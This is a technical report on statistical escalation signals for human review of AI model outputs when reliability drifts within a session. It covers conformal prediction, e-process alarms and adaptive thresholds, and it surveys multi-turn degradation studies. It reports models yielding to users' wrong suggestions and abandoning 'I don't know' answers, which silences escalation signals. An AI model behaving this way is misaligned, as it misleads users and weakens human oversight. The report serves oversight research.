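# Uncertainty guarantees and escalation signals for AI models whose reliability changes during a session

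## Prediction sets, exchangeability and what a valid alarm means

Language models now carry out long tasks, such as support conversations or coding, in which each output depends on the ones before it. Nobody can check every output, so operators usually want a human to review only the doubtful ones. A common approach is to send an output to a person when the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Methods from uncertainty quantification can set that threshold so that the error rate has a proven bound. Many of these bounds assume that the model is as reliable at the end of the task as at the start.

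In this report, a session is one continuous conversation or agent task, and a turn is one model output within it, which can be a reply, a reasoning step or a tool call. Within-session drift is a change during a session in the probability that the next output is wrong. An escalation signal is a rule for passing a turn or a session to a human, based on the information available so far. A label records whether an output was right, as determined by a person, a test or a later outcome.

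In a hypothetical 40-turn session, an AI assistant helps a bookkeeper by assigning one expense to an account at each turn. It is right 90% of the time for the first 20 turns. From turn 21 it is right only 60% of the time, because the conversation has grown long and early mistakes have started to influence later entries. The expected number of errors is two in the first half and eight in the second.

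### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the method, which needs a trained model and a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not see in training.

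1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction worse. A usual choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate.
2. Compute the score of the right answer on each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the tolerated miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
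4. On a new case, put into the set every candidate whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the bookkeeper has 19 labelled expenses and wants 90% coverage. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest scores are 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88, the threshold is 0.70, and the set includes every account to which the assistant gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the assistant gives 0.85 to travel, 0.10 to meals and 0.05 to office costs, the set contains only travel. If it gives them 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the set contains travel and meals.

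Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if ties between scores are broken at random, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold for any model, but a bad model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score made of pure noise gives valid coverage, with sets that are random samples of the possible answers.

The coverage target also sets a minimum number of calibration cases, because the position in step 3 must not exceed n. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) calls this condition feasibility. It requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With eight cases and a 90% target, the position is nine but there are only eight scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every candidate enters the set.

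Nine cases are enough for the theorem, but they give a poor threshold. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the bookkeeper might have collected, and with nine cases the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. In about 13% of draws (0.8 to the ninth power), all nine scores fall in the lower 80% of the population, and the threshold then covers fewer than 80% of future cases. Larger sets reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) calculates that with 500 cases and a 10% target, there is a 48% chance that the actual miss rate exceeds 10%. The excess is usually small, since the miss rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

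A prediction set becomes an escalation signal when its size determines what happens next. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied this to three language models debating multiple-choice questions over four rounds. If the set held one answer, the system acted on it. If it held several, a human received the shortlist. If it was empty because no candidate was probable enough, the case went to full review. On 4,158 test questions from eight subjects, the models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. At a 95% coverage target, the final set held more than one answer in 81.9% of those cases. The rule would also have escalated 31.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on the right answer. Only 6.2% of law questions ever reached a single-answer set.

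Simple cut-offs on the top probability or on the spread of the probabilities caught 79.4% to 80.0% of the same wrong agreements. The conformal step therefore hardly improved detection in this experiment, but it added a coverage guarantee at each round and a list of candidates for the reviewer.

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all turns, so one-answer sets can be right less than 90% of the time. If half of all turns produce larger sets that always contain the right answer, every miss falls on the one-answer sets in the other half, which are then wrong 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in law, where questions that settled on one answer before the final round were answered correctly 90.0% of the time under a 95% coverage target. Controlling selective risk, the error rate among outputs released without human review, takes a different calculation.

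### Where exchangeability enters

The proof of coverage assumes only that the data are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Informally, the data would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences.

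Adding the right answer's score on the new turn to the bookkeeper's 19 calibration scores gives 20 scores. If these are exchangeable and have no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20. The right answer enters the set exactly when its score has a rank of 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds without any other assumption about the model or the data.

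Within a session, the order of turns does carry information. Turn 35 has a longer context than turn 5, and that context includes the model's earlier mistakes and the user's reactions to them. In the running example, a wrong answer is four times as likely at turn 35 as at turn 5. A threshold of 0.70, computed on cases that resemble the first half of the session, is not guaranteed to give 90% coverage in the second half. If the right account scores above 0.70 on three of every ten late turns, coverage drops to 70% on those turns and to 80% over the session. Escalations may not increase, because a model that becomes less accurate while its stated probabilities stay high keeps producing one-answer sets, which don't trigger escalation.

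Whole sessions can be exchangeable even when the turns inside them are not. One could calibrate turn 30 on the thirtieth turns of past sessions, and the ranking argument would work again, provided the new session comes from the same mix of users, tasks and model versions. But the 90% coverage would be an average over good and bad sessions, and coverage at turn 30 of the bad ones could be far lower.

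### From coverage to other losses

Many outputs are partly right. If a turn should list every invoice that breaks a spending rule, the natural loss is the share of those invoices that the list misses. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, extends the method from misses to losses of this kind. It requires a setting λ that makes the output more cautious, for example by lengthening the list, and a loss that never exceeds some bound B and never rises as λ rises. The procedure takes the smallest λ for which

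n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The second term gives the unseen case the worst possible loss. When B is 1 and α is 10%, that term alone exceeds α unless n is at least 9, the same minimum as before. The minimums match because, with a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. In one of the paper's tests, on images of gut polyps with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the average share of missed pixels over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

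Exchangeability is needed here for the same reason, since the new case must be equally likely to be any one of the n + 1. The condition that the loss never rises also matters for escalation. A stricter release threshold reduces both the errors and the outputs released, so the error rate among released outputs can rise or fall. For losses that don't meet this condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

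Two later papers address this gap. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps and shows that a stability property can replace the monotonicity condition. Roughly, the property is that adding or removing one case barely changes the result. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the control setting to an agent's policy, so the setting governs which actions the agent takes. The expected loss need not fall steadily there either, so the paper needs a separate argument for that case.

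### Four kinds of guarantee

Two methods with the same stated error bound of 10% can guarantee quite different things. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sorts the guarantees in this literature into four kinds.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | In a 40-turn session |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon | Error at one point settled in advance | A bound for turn 40 does not cover a check at turn 12 |
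| Long-run average | Average error over many turns | 36 right answers followed by 4 wrong ones meet a 10% target |
| Valid at each single time | Probability of error at any one turn named in advance | A 10% chance of a miss at every turn means four misses per session on average |
| Anytime-valid | Error at all turns at once, however often someone checks | A single 5% allowance covers all 40 turns |

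*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that adjusts the threshold after each error and guarantees coverage as a long-run average. Split conformal prediction, recalibrated for each turn, guarantees coverage at each turn separately, but not across all turns together. According to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, if the calibration set is large and turns are independent, the chance that m sets all contain the right answer is about (1 − α)^m, where α is the miss rate allowed at each turn. For 40 turns at 90% coverage, that is 1.5%. One way to have all 40 sets correct with 90% probability is to divide the 10% miss rate across the turns, allowing 0.25% at each. The smallest usable calibration set then grows from 9 cases to 399, and the prediction sets also get larger.

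Khosravi and Huo motivate their work with a hospital whose contract caps flagged outputs at 5% of those its clinical assistant releases. The cap applies to this hospital's own outputs at every moment, so a good average across many hospitals would not satisfy it. A good average over the year would not be enough either, because a cluster of early failures would already breach the cap.

Escalation signals are similar, since a reviewer may check them after every turn and act as soon as one fires. Suppose a test with a 5% false alarm rate checks at each turn whether the assistant has become unreliable. If the assistant stays reliable for all 40 turns and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, and the average session produces two. Tests that reuse the accumulated data are correlated, so the probability of at least one false alarm grows more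 slowly, but it still grows. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives an old name for testing until an alarm fires, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The debate system of Wang and colleagues has the same weakness, because its coverage guarantee holds at each round chosen in advance but not when the debate stops at the first prediction set that contains one answer.

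### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Anytime-valid tests avoid the problem by measuring evidence as a gambler's wealth. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the assistant still errs at most 10% of the time. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and bets their whole wealth at each turn, at odds that are fair if the error rate is exactly 10%. A bet designed for an error rate of 40% multiplies the wealth by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after a wrong answer and by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 after a right one. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. So the gambler cannot expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true.

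Wealth of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that under the null hypothesis the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If a gambler could reach 20 units with a probability above 5%, stopping at that moment would give an expected wealth above 1, and the game would not be fair. An alarm that fires at 20 units therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole session, with no correction for the number of looks. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) states that methods based on e-values (the single-step version) and e-processes are the only admissible ones for this purpose, meaning that one of them can match or improve on any other valid method.

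The null hypothesis can also be exchangeability itself. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates rank each new score among the earlier ones, convert the rank into a p-value, and let the gambler bet that the p-values will be small. The simplest bet in their textbook at most doubles the wealth each turn, so even after a drastic change, the wealth takes at least five turns to grow from 1 to 20.

Validity in this sense only limits the rate of false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is correct also depends on how common drift is. If 50 of 1,000 sessions drift and the alarm catches 30 of them, a 5% false alarm rate allows up to about 48 false alarms in the other 950 sessions, in which case most alarms would be false. Validity also does not guarantee high power, which is the share of failing sessions in which an alarm is raised.

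In the bookkeeper's session, the assistant makes only two errors in the first 20 turns, so the gambler loses money on nearly all of those turns and is left with about 0.01. The next 20 turns include eight errors and multiply the gambler's wealth about 500-fold, to roughly 5.5. It never reaches 20, so the session ends without an alarm, though the 5% guarantee holds throughout. Had the assistant been wrong 40% of the time from the start, with its errors spread evenly, the wealth would have passed 20 at turn 10.

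The gambler can avoid part of the loss. Ramdas and colleagues note that an average of e-processes is also an e-process if the weights are fixed in advance, so the gambler can split the unit into 40 equal stakes and start one bet at each turn. If errors are spread evenly within each half of the session, the total passes 20 at turn 35, which is 15 turns and six wrong entries after the drop. This assumes that someone labels every entry as soon as the assistant makes it.

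## How model reliability changes within a session

The error rate of the bookkeeper's assistant jumps from 10% to 40% at turn 21. Real data are harder to read, because the average error rate can rise with the turn number even if no session gets worse. Suppose 80 of 100 sessions are easy, have an error rate of 5% and end after 10 turns. The other 20 are hard, have an error rate of 30% and continue to turn 40. The average error rate is then 10% at turn 5 and 30% at turn 30. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents' failed episodes ran longer than successful ones because of retries and stalls. Experiments that hold the task fixed and change only the history avoid mistaking this difference in session length for a decline in reliability.

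### Errors in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes such an experiment with simple addition. Each model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counts as right if the total changes by the right amount, so an earlier mistake does not by itself make later turns wrong.

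The first test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sessions. A constant accuracy of 95% per turn would produce the same result, so the evidence of drift is that accuracy on individual turns also declined as the sessions went on.

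To separate the possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect in this condition. But accuracy at turn 100 fell for both small and large models as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and attribute it to training, which rewards a model for continuing its context in the most likely way, so a context full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

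Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their context does not include reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that answer directly, while a prompt to check their own answers did not fully remove it. These results may not carry over to tasks in which earlier outputs change the environment, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message cannot ignore the consequences.

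Errors cluster strongly in agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. They had labels for every step (one action, with the reasoning before it and the result after it) in the software engineering and computer-use runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The gap was smaller in the reasoning traces of *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), where the figures were 3.1% and 8.9%.

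These comparisons pool different tasks, and a hard task can produce many errors without any of them causing the next. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where they review the evidence. They accept a causal reading for only two designs, the altered histories of Sinha and colleagues and a comparison of repeated agent runs with the same model and task. In the repeated runs, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave the usual path if the previous call had left it. Some of the clustering is therefore probably causal, but the ratios of 11 to 14 in the data of Rahman and colleagues likely overstate how much.

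An early mistake can also stay hidden for a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 40-turn session, this would mean a fault at about turn 7 and a visible symptom about 27 turns later. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that was correct on its own, so a reviewer who reads only the last output will usually find nothing wrong.

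How much the error rate rises also depends on what the labels count as an error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, has a category for turns in which the current work is correct but the result is wrong because of an earlier mistake. This was the largest category of errors specific to long sessions, which together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and a larger share of other models' failures. Sinha and colleagues would have scored the turns in this category as correct. If the bookkeeper's assistant picks the wrong tax rate at turn 3 and applies it faithfully afterwards, it makes one error under Sinha and colleagues' rule and dozens under the *LongDS-Bench* rule.

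### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Users often reveal what they want over several messages. In 2025, Laban and colleagues found that models performed an average of 39% worse across six kinds of task when instructions were spread over several messages than when the same instructions came in a single message. They called the effect "lost in conversation".

The loss persists in newer models, though it is smaller in the newest two tested. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 627 instructions and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Losses were largest for function calls and database queries and smallest for summaries. Each reply had a limit of 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the losses might be smaller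 under normal settings.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the losses. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, far less than the losses above. Function-calling scores rose by 0.223, while programming scores fell by 0.133, presumably because earlier code helps with writing later code. On tasks scored pass or fail, the change turned 50.9% of failures into passes and 14.7% of passes into failures. Some of these reversals are noise. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 selected edits of single replies, only 43 had the same type of effect in all three runs.

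Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found that part of the loss does not come from spreading a question over several turns. They tested ten models on 750 questions that require several facts, mostly with a search system supplying documents. Each question came in three forms: the original wording, a single message listing all the clues, and one clue per turn. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

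Without search, the models scored 4.0 points lower on the turn-by-turn version than on the original wording. Rewording accounted for 2.5 points of the drop, and spreading the clues over several turns accounted for 1.5. With a keyword search system, rewording lowered scores by 11.7 points, but spreading the clues over turns raised them by 5.2, since each new search was another chance to find the right documents. Averaged over seven search systems, scores on the turn-by-turn version were 5.1 points lower than on the original, a relative drop of 11.7%.

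GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both versions but lost 5.4 points, so a strong single-turn score does not predict a small loss. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but the variation between its repeated runs nearly doubled. Across all models, the gap between good and bad runs of the same question grew from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while the good runs lost only 1.9 points. An operator who calibrates on average performance would miss most of this change.

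These studies compare two versions of a task, not early and late turns of one session. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) comes closer to comparing turns. In its 2,620 conversations, a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-up requests. All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request, but the follow-ups are different requests and may be harder. The best agent fulfilled 69.6% of requests, and it fulfilled all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. If success on each request were independent, that second figure would be at most 33.7% (0.696 cubed). Successes therefore cluster in some conversations and failures in others, as they would if some conversations were harder throughout.

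### Suggestions, new requirements and standing rules

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. A model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. At each later turn, the user suggests another wrong answer, and the model must keep its choice or switch. The score is the share of questions on which the model keeps the right answer to the end. On two of the question sets, 14 of the 17 models scored below their accuracy with all options shown at once, and on the third, 16 did.

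A score can fall this way even if the model does not get worse from turn to turn. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in to each suggestion would keep the right answer through three suggestions in only 86% of cases. The guarantees in the previous section apply differently to the two situations, because a constant error rate per turn is compatible with exchangeable turns and a rising one is not.

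The losses were larger when the model should have abstained. Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so the model should have kept answering "none of the above". On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the average loss compared with showing all options at once was 32.4 percentage points for abstention and 16.4 for accuracy. On published case reports from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy but 29.5 points of abstention. When models gave up an abstention, they often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. This is a problem for any system that escalates when the model says "I don't know", because that signal can disappear under mild pressure while accuracy barely changes.

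When a user adds requirements during a programming session, a model can break code that used to work. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, turned 542 small Python tasks into conversations of eight turns. After the model writes the initial code, the user asks for input checks, more input types, caching, a new function, conversion to a class, logging and a faster algorithm. The original tests run again after every turn. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had earlier been correct. The six models tested, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, are old by late-2026 standards.

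The steepest losses followed the requests for input checks and more input types, at turns 2 and 3. Every conversation used the same order, so the data cannot separate the effect of the turn number from that of the request. The losses seem avoidable where automatic tests exist. When Ma and colleagues ran the earlier tests on each new version and allowed one retry after a failure, DeepSeek-V3's quality at the last turn rose from 75.8% to 87.9%.

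Newer models mostly keep to a standing instruction over short conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a rule at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and checked whether they followed it at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 62.4% of checks, and its success rate fell by 10 percentage points between turns 3 and 12. Each model had about 25 checks per turn, so this drop represents two or three answers and is less certain than the low average. In 88.6% of failures, the model could still state the rule when asked, so asking a model whether it remembers its instructions is a poor test of whether it follows them.

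Similar differences between models appear in *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 performed almost as well when the state of the conversation changed, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open models got clearly worse.

Models from 2026 still do worse when instructions arrive piecemeal, and they still score lower on follow-up requests. A general decline with turn number is much less evident, at least over a dozen turns. It is unclear whether self-conditioning persists, because the evidence that reasoning removes it comes from one family of models on an artificial task. None of these measurements covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

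### Confidence and accuracy change separately

A fall in accuracy would matter less for escalation if the model's confidence fell with it, since more outputs would then drop below the threshold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measure whether this happens with the expected calibration error at turn T, or ECE@T. They take the outputs at turn T from many sessions, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

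ECE@T = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k, and n is the total at turn T. If the bookkeeper's assistant always states a confidence of 90%, its calibration error is zero at turn 5, when it is right 90% of the time, and 30 percentage points at turn 35, when it is right 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues asked three small models factual questions, then sent a message meant to talk them out of their answers. They used the average probability of the words in the answer as the confidence score. Calibration error rose between turn 1 and turn 2 for every model on every question set.

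| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 26.4 | 7.3 → 21.6 | 24.1 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 → 33.4 | 12.1 → 24.2 | 34.1 → 49.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 → 15.5 | 15.0 → 21.1 | 22.4 → 26.2 |

The models became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations in which Llama's confidence rose, its answer had changed from right to wrong. A system that released answers above a confidence threshold would have been more likely to release these wrong answers than the correct ones they replaced. Later evidence may not help much. In *Not One Belief* (2026), when a model repeated an error after being asked the question again, evidence corrected it only if the evidence contained the answer.

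Calibration error computed over all turns together can hide miscalibration at individual turns, because overconfidence at one turn can cancel underconfidence at another within the same bin. Gemma's calibration error on TriviaQA was 10.2 at turn 1 and 15.5 at turn 2, but only 7.8 when Zhang and colleagues pooled all turns. ECE@T avoids this cancellation, but it needs many sessions because each has only one output at turn T. It can show that turn 2 is risky in general, but checking reliability within a single session requires a sequential test.

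Frontier models may behave differently from these small ones, but their developers publish little data that would show whether they do. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the GPT-4 report was the last for a major frontier release to include calibration curves.

The same kind of change breaks conformal guarantees. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answering multiple-choice questions alone, then showed the models an invented conversation in which six other participants all gave the same answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when that answer was wrong and rose to about 94% when it was right. With a 95% target, wrong answers from the others reduced coverage to about 86%. The questions stayed the same, and only the probability the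 model assigned to the right answer changed. In a long session, the model's own earlier answers or a user's objections could have a similar effect.

### Four patterns of drift

The evidence points to four patterns, and a statistic that works for one can fail on another. The simplest is a sudden drop in reliability, which can follow a persuasive message and also occurred in the bookkeeper's session. Because the error rate changes at one turn, a test can search for that turn and give less weight to the turns before it.

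A gradual decline has no single turn at which reliability drops. Suppose the assistant's error probability rises evenly from 10% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 40. The expected total is still 10 errors, but about 3.5 now fall in the first half and 6.5 in the second, compared with 2 and 8 in the earlier example. The difference between the halves is half as large, so a test needs more turns to detect it. Adjusting a threshold slightly after each turn suits this case better than searching for a break. Gradual failure is common in agent runs. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs.

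Even when errors cause further errors, the average error rate may soon stop rising. If the chance of an error depends only on the previous step, the software-engineering figures of Rahman and colleagues imply an error rate that settles at 4.8% within a few steps. The errors still come in clusters, so 40 steps give only about as much information about the average error rate as 18 independent steps, or 12 with the computer-use figures.

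Clustered errors can also push the gambler's alarm rate above 5% in sessions with an acceptable average error rate. The 5% false alarm rate in the previous section holds if the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%. In the software example, the average error rate is well below 10%, but the chance rises to 40.4% right after an error, so the gambler's expected wealth then doubles with the next bet. The reviewer may still want these alarms, because stepping in early can stop a cluster. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never corrected, compared with about 60% if each error has a 25% chance of correction per step.

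In the last pattern, the tasks get harder and the model stays the same. Suppose the bookkeeper starts entering foreign receipts at turn 21, and the assistant has always been right on only 60% of those. The labels look the same as they would after a sudden drop, so a test that tracks the error rate cannot distinguish the two. A test that compares errors with stated confidence can, provided the assistant also states about 60% confidence on foreign receipts. A fixed confidence threshold then still works, and correctly sends more entries to a person. If the assistant's confidence is unreliable, the operator can calibrate foreign receipts separately, or give them more weight in the calibration set to match the new mix. Such reweighting would not have helped in Hu and Su's experiment, where the mix of questions never changed.

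## Adjusting the threshold after each error

The bookkeeper's threshold of 0.70 fails in the second half of the session because it was set using cases that resemble the first half. Adaptive conformal inference corrects the threshold without diagnosing what changed. It requires only feedback after each turn on whether the prediction set contained the right answer, and it makes the next set larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a hit.

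### The update

Gibbs and Candès keep the calibration scores and vary the tolerated miss rate. Turn t uses its own level α_t in place of the fixed α. Once the label arrives, err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not, and the level moves to

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is still the long-run target, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. A lower level means a higher threshold and a larger set. At a level of zero or below, the set contains every possible answer, and at a level of one or above it is empty.

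A set misses when it leaves out the right account, so the assistant's first choice can be wrong without a miss. Suppose two of the first 20 sets miss, which is exactly the target rate, so the level is back at its starting value of 0.10 at turn 21. If the assistant gives the right account a probability below 0.12 on each of the next three turns, all three sets miss. The thresholds below use the bookkeeper's 19 calibration scores and the quantile of Gibbs and Candès, which omits the extra case that split conformal prediction adds.

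| Turn | Level | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| 22 | 0.055 | 0.70 |
| 23 | 0.010 | 0.88 |
| 24 | −0.035 | None, every account enters |
| 31 | 0.000 | None, every account enters |
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.88 |

The first miss does not change the threshold, because 19 scores are too few for such a small adjustment to have an effect. Every turn from 24 to 31 is escalated, and the bookkeeper gets a list of all accounts instead of a shortlist. These eight turns count as hits even if the assistant's first choice is wrong each time, because the full list always includes the correct account. The threshold's return to a finite value at turn 32 is therefore not evidence that the assistant has recovered.

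The update also needs a label for every turn, including turns where the prediction set contained only one answer and so triggered no review. A person or an automated checker has to check every turn promptly, which is the work an escalation signal should save. Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels as an open problem.

### Why the average approaches the target

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is at or below zero, the set is full, so the turn is a hit and the level rises. When the level is at or above one, the set is empty, so the turn is a miss and the level falls. Each update is smaller than γ, so the level never passes zero or one by more than γ.

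Second, adding up the updates over T turns makes all the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

Since the final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT). This bound shrinks to zero as T grows.

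The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds however fast the data drift, and even if they depend on the model's earlier outputs or come from an adversary who knows the method.

### What the bound is worth over 40 turns

With α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 40, the bound is 0.95/2, or about 0.48, so a miss rate of 57% would satisfy it. At γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound is 4.5, which no miss rate could violate. Lowering the bound to 0.02 takes 950 turns at the larger step size and 9,050 at the smaller.

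Most of that width concerns sessions with too few misses, but an operator worries about too many. The level can rise far above 0.10, towards one, but it can fall only a short way before the sets become full. Using only the lower limit bounds the excess miss rate at (α_1 + γ)/(γT), which is 0.075 for γ = 0.05 and T = 40. An exact count gives a slightly tighter bound. A miss can happen only while the level is above zero, so the level never drops below −0.045. A seventh miss within 40 turns would take it to −0.05 or lower, so at most six of the 40 sets can miss, whatever the data.

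That guarantee is informative for a single session, but it doesn't limit the number of escalations or restrict when the misses happen. If the assistant gave the right account almost no probability from the first turn on, six sets would miss and the other 34 would be full. All six misses could also fall on the last six turns, because the level after 34 hits is 0.27, which is high enough to allow them. At γ = 0.005 the same calculation allows 24 misses, so the result depends on a large step size.

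The miss rate in a typical session is closer to the target than the two-sided bound guarantees. Over 40 independent turns, each with a 10% chance of a miss, the miss rate has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. Gibbs and Candès argue that in a stable environment the misses under their update vary no more than independent ones, because each miss makes the next one less likely.

Replacing each miss with its probability gives the average reaction to a shift. In the second half of the running example, a threshold set to miss 10% of the time misses 30%. Suppose the miss probability remains three times the set level when that level is lowered. The level that produces 10% misses is then 0.033, and each turn closes a fraction 3γ of the remaining gap. With a step size of γ = 0.05, the expected number of misses in the last 20 turns is 3.3, compared with six under the fixed threshold. With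 γ = 0.005 it is 5.5, so the smaller step hardly helps before the session ends.

Even in sessions where nothing goes wrong, the larger step will sometimes push the level to zero by chance and escalate everything. If the miss probability equals the level, as it should with good calibration, the update makes the level vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.047 at γ = 0.05 and 0.015 at γ = 0.005.

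Gibbs and Candès derive a rule for this trade-off by assuming that the environment keeps changing at a steady average rate. Their error bound is smallest when γ is the square root of twice the average change per turn in the right level. In the running example, the right level falls once, from 0.10 to 0.033, which averages 0.0017 per turn over the session and gives a γ of about 0.058. The operator would need to know the size of the drift in advance to use this formula.

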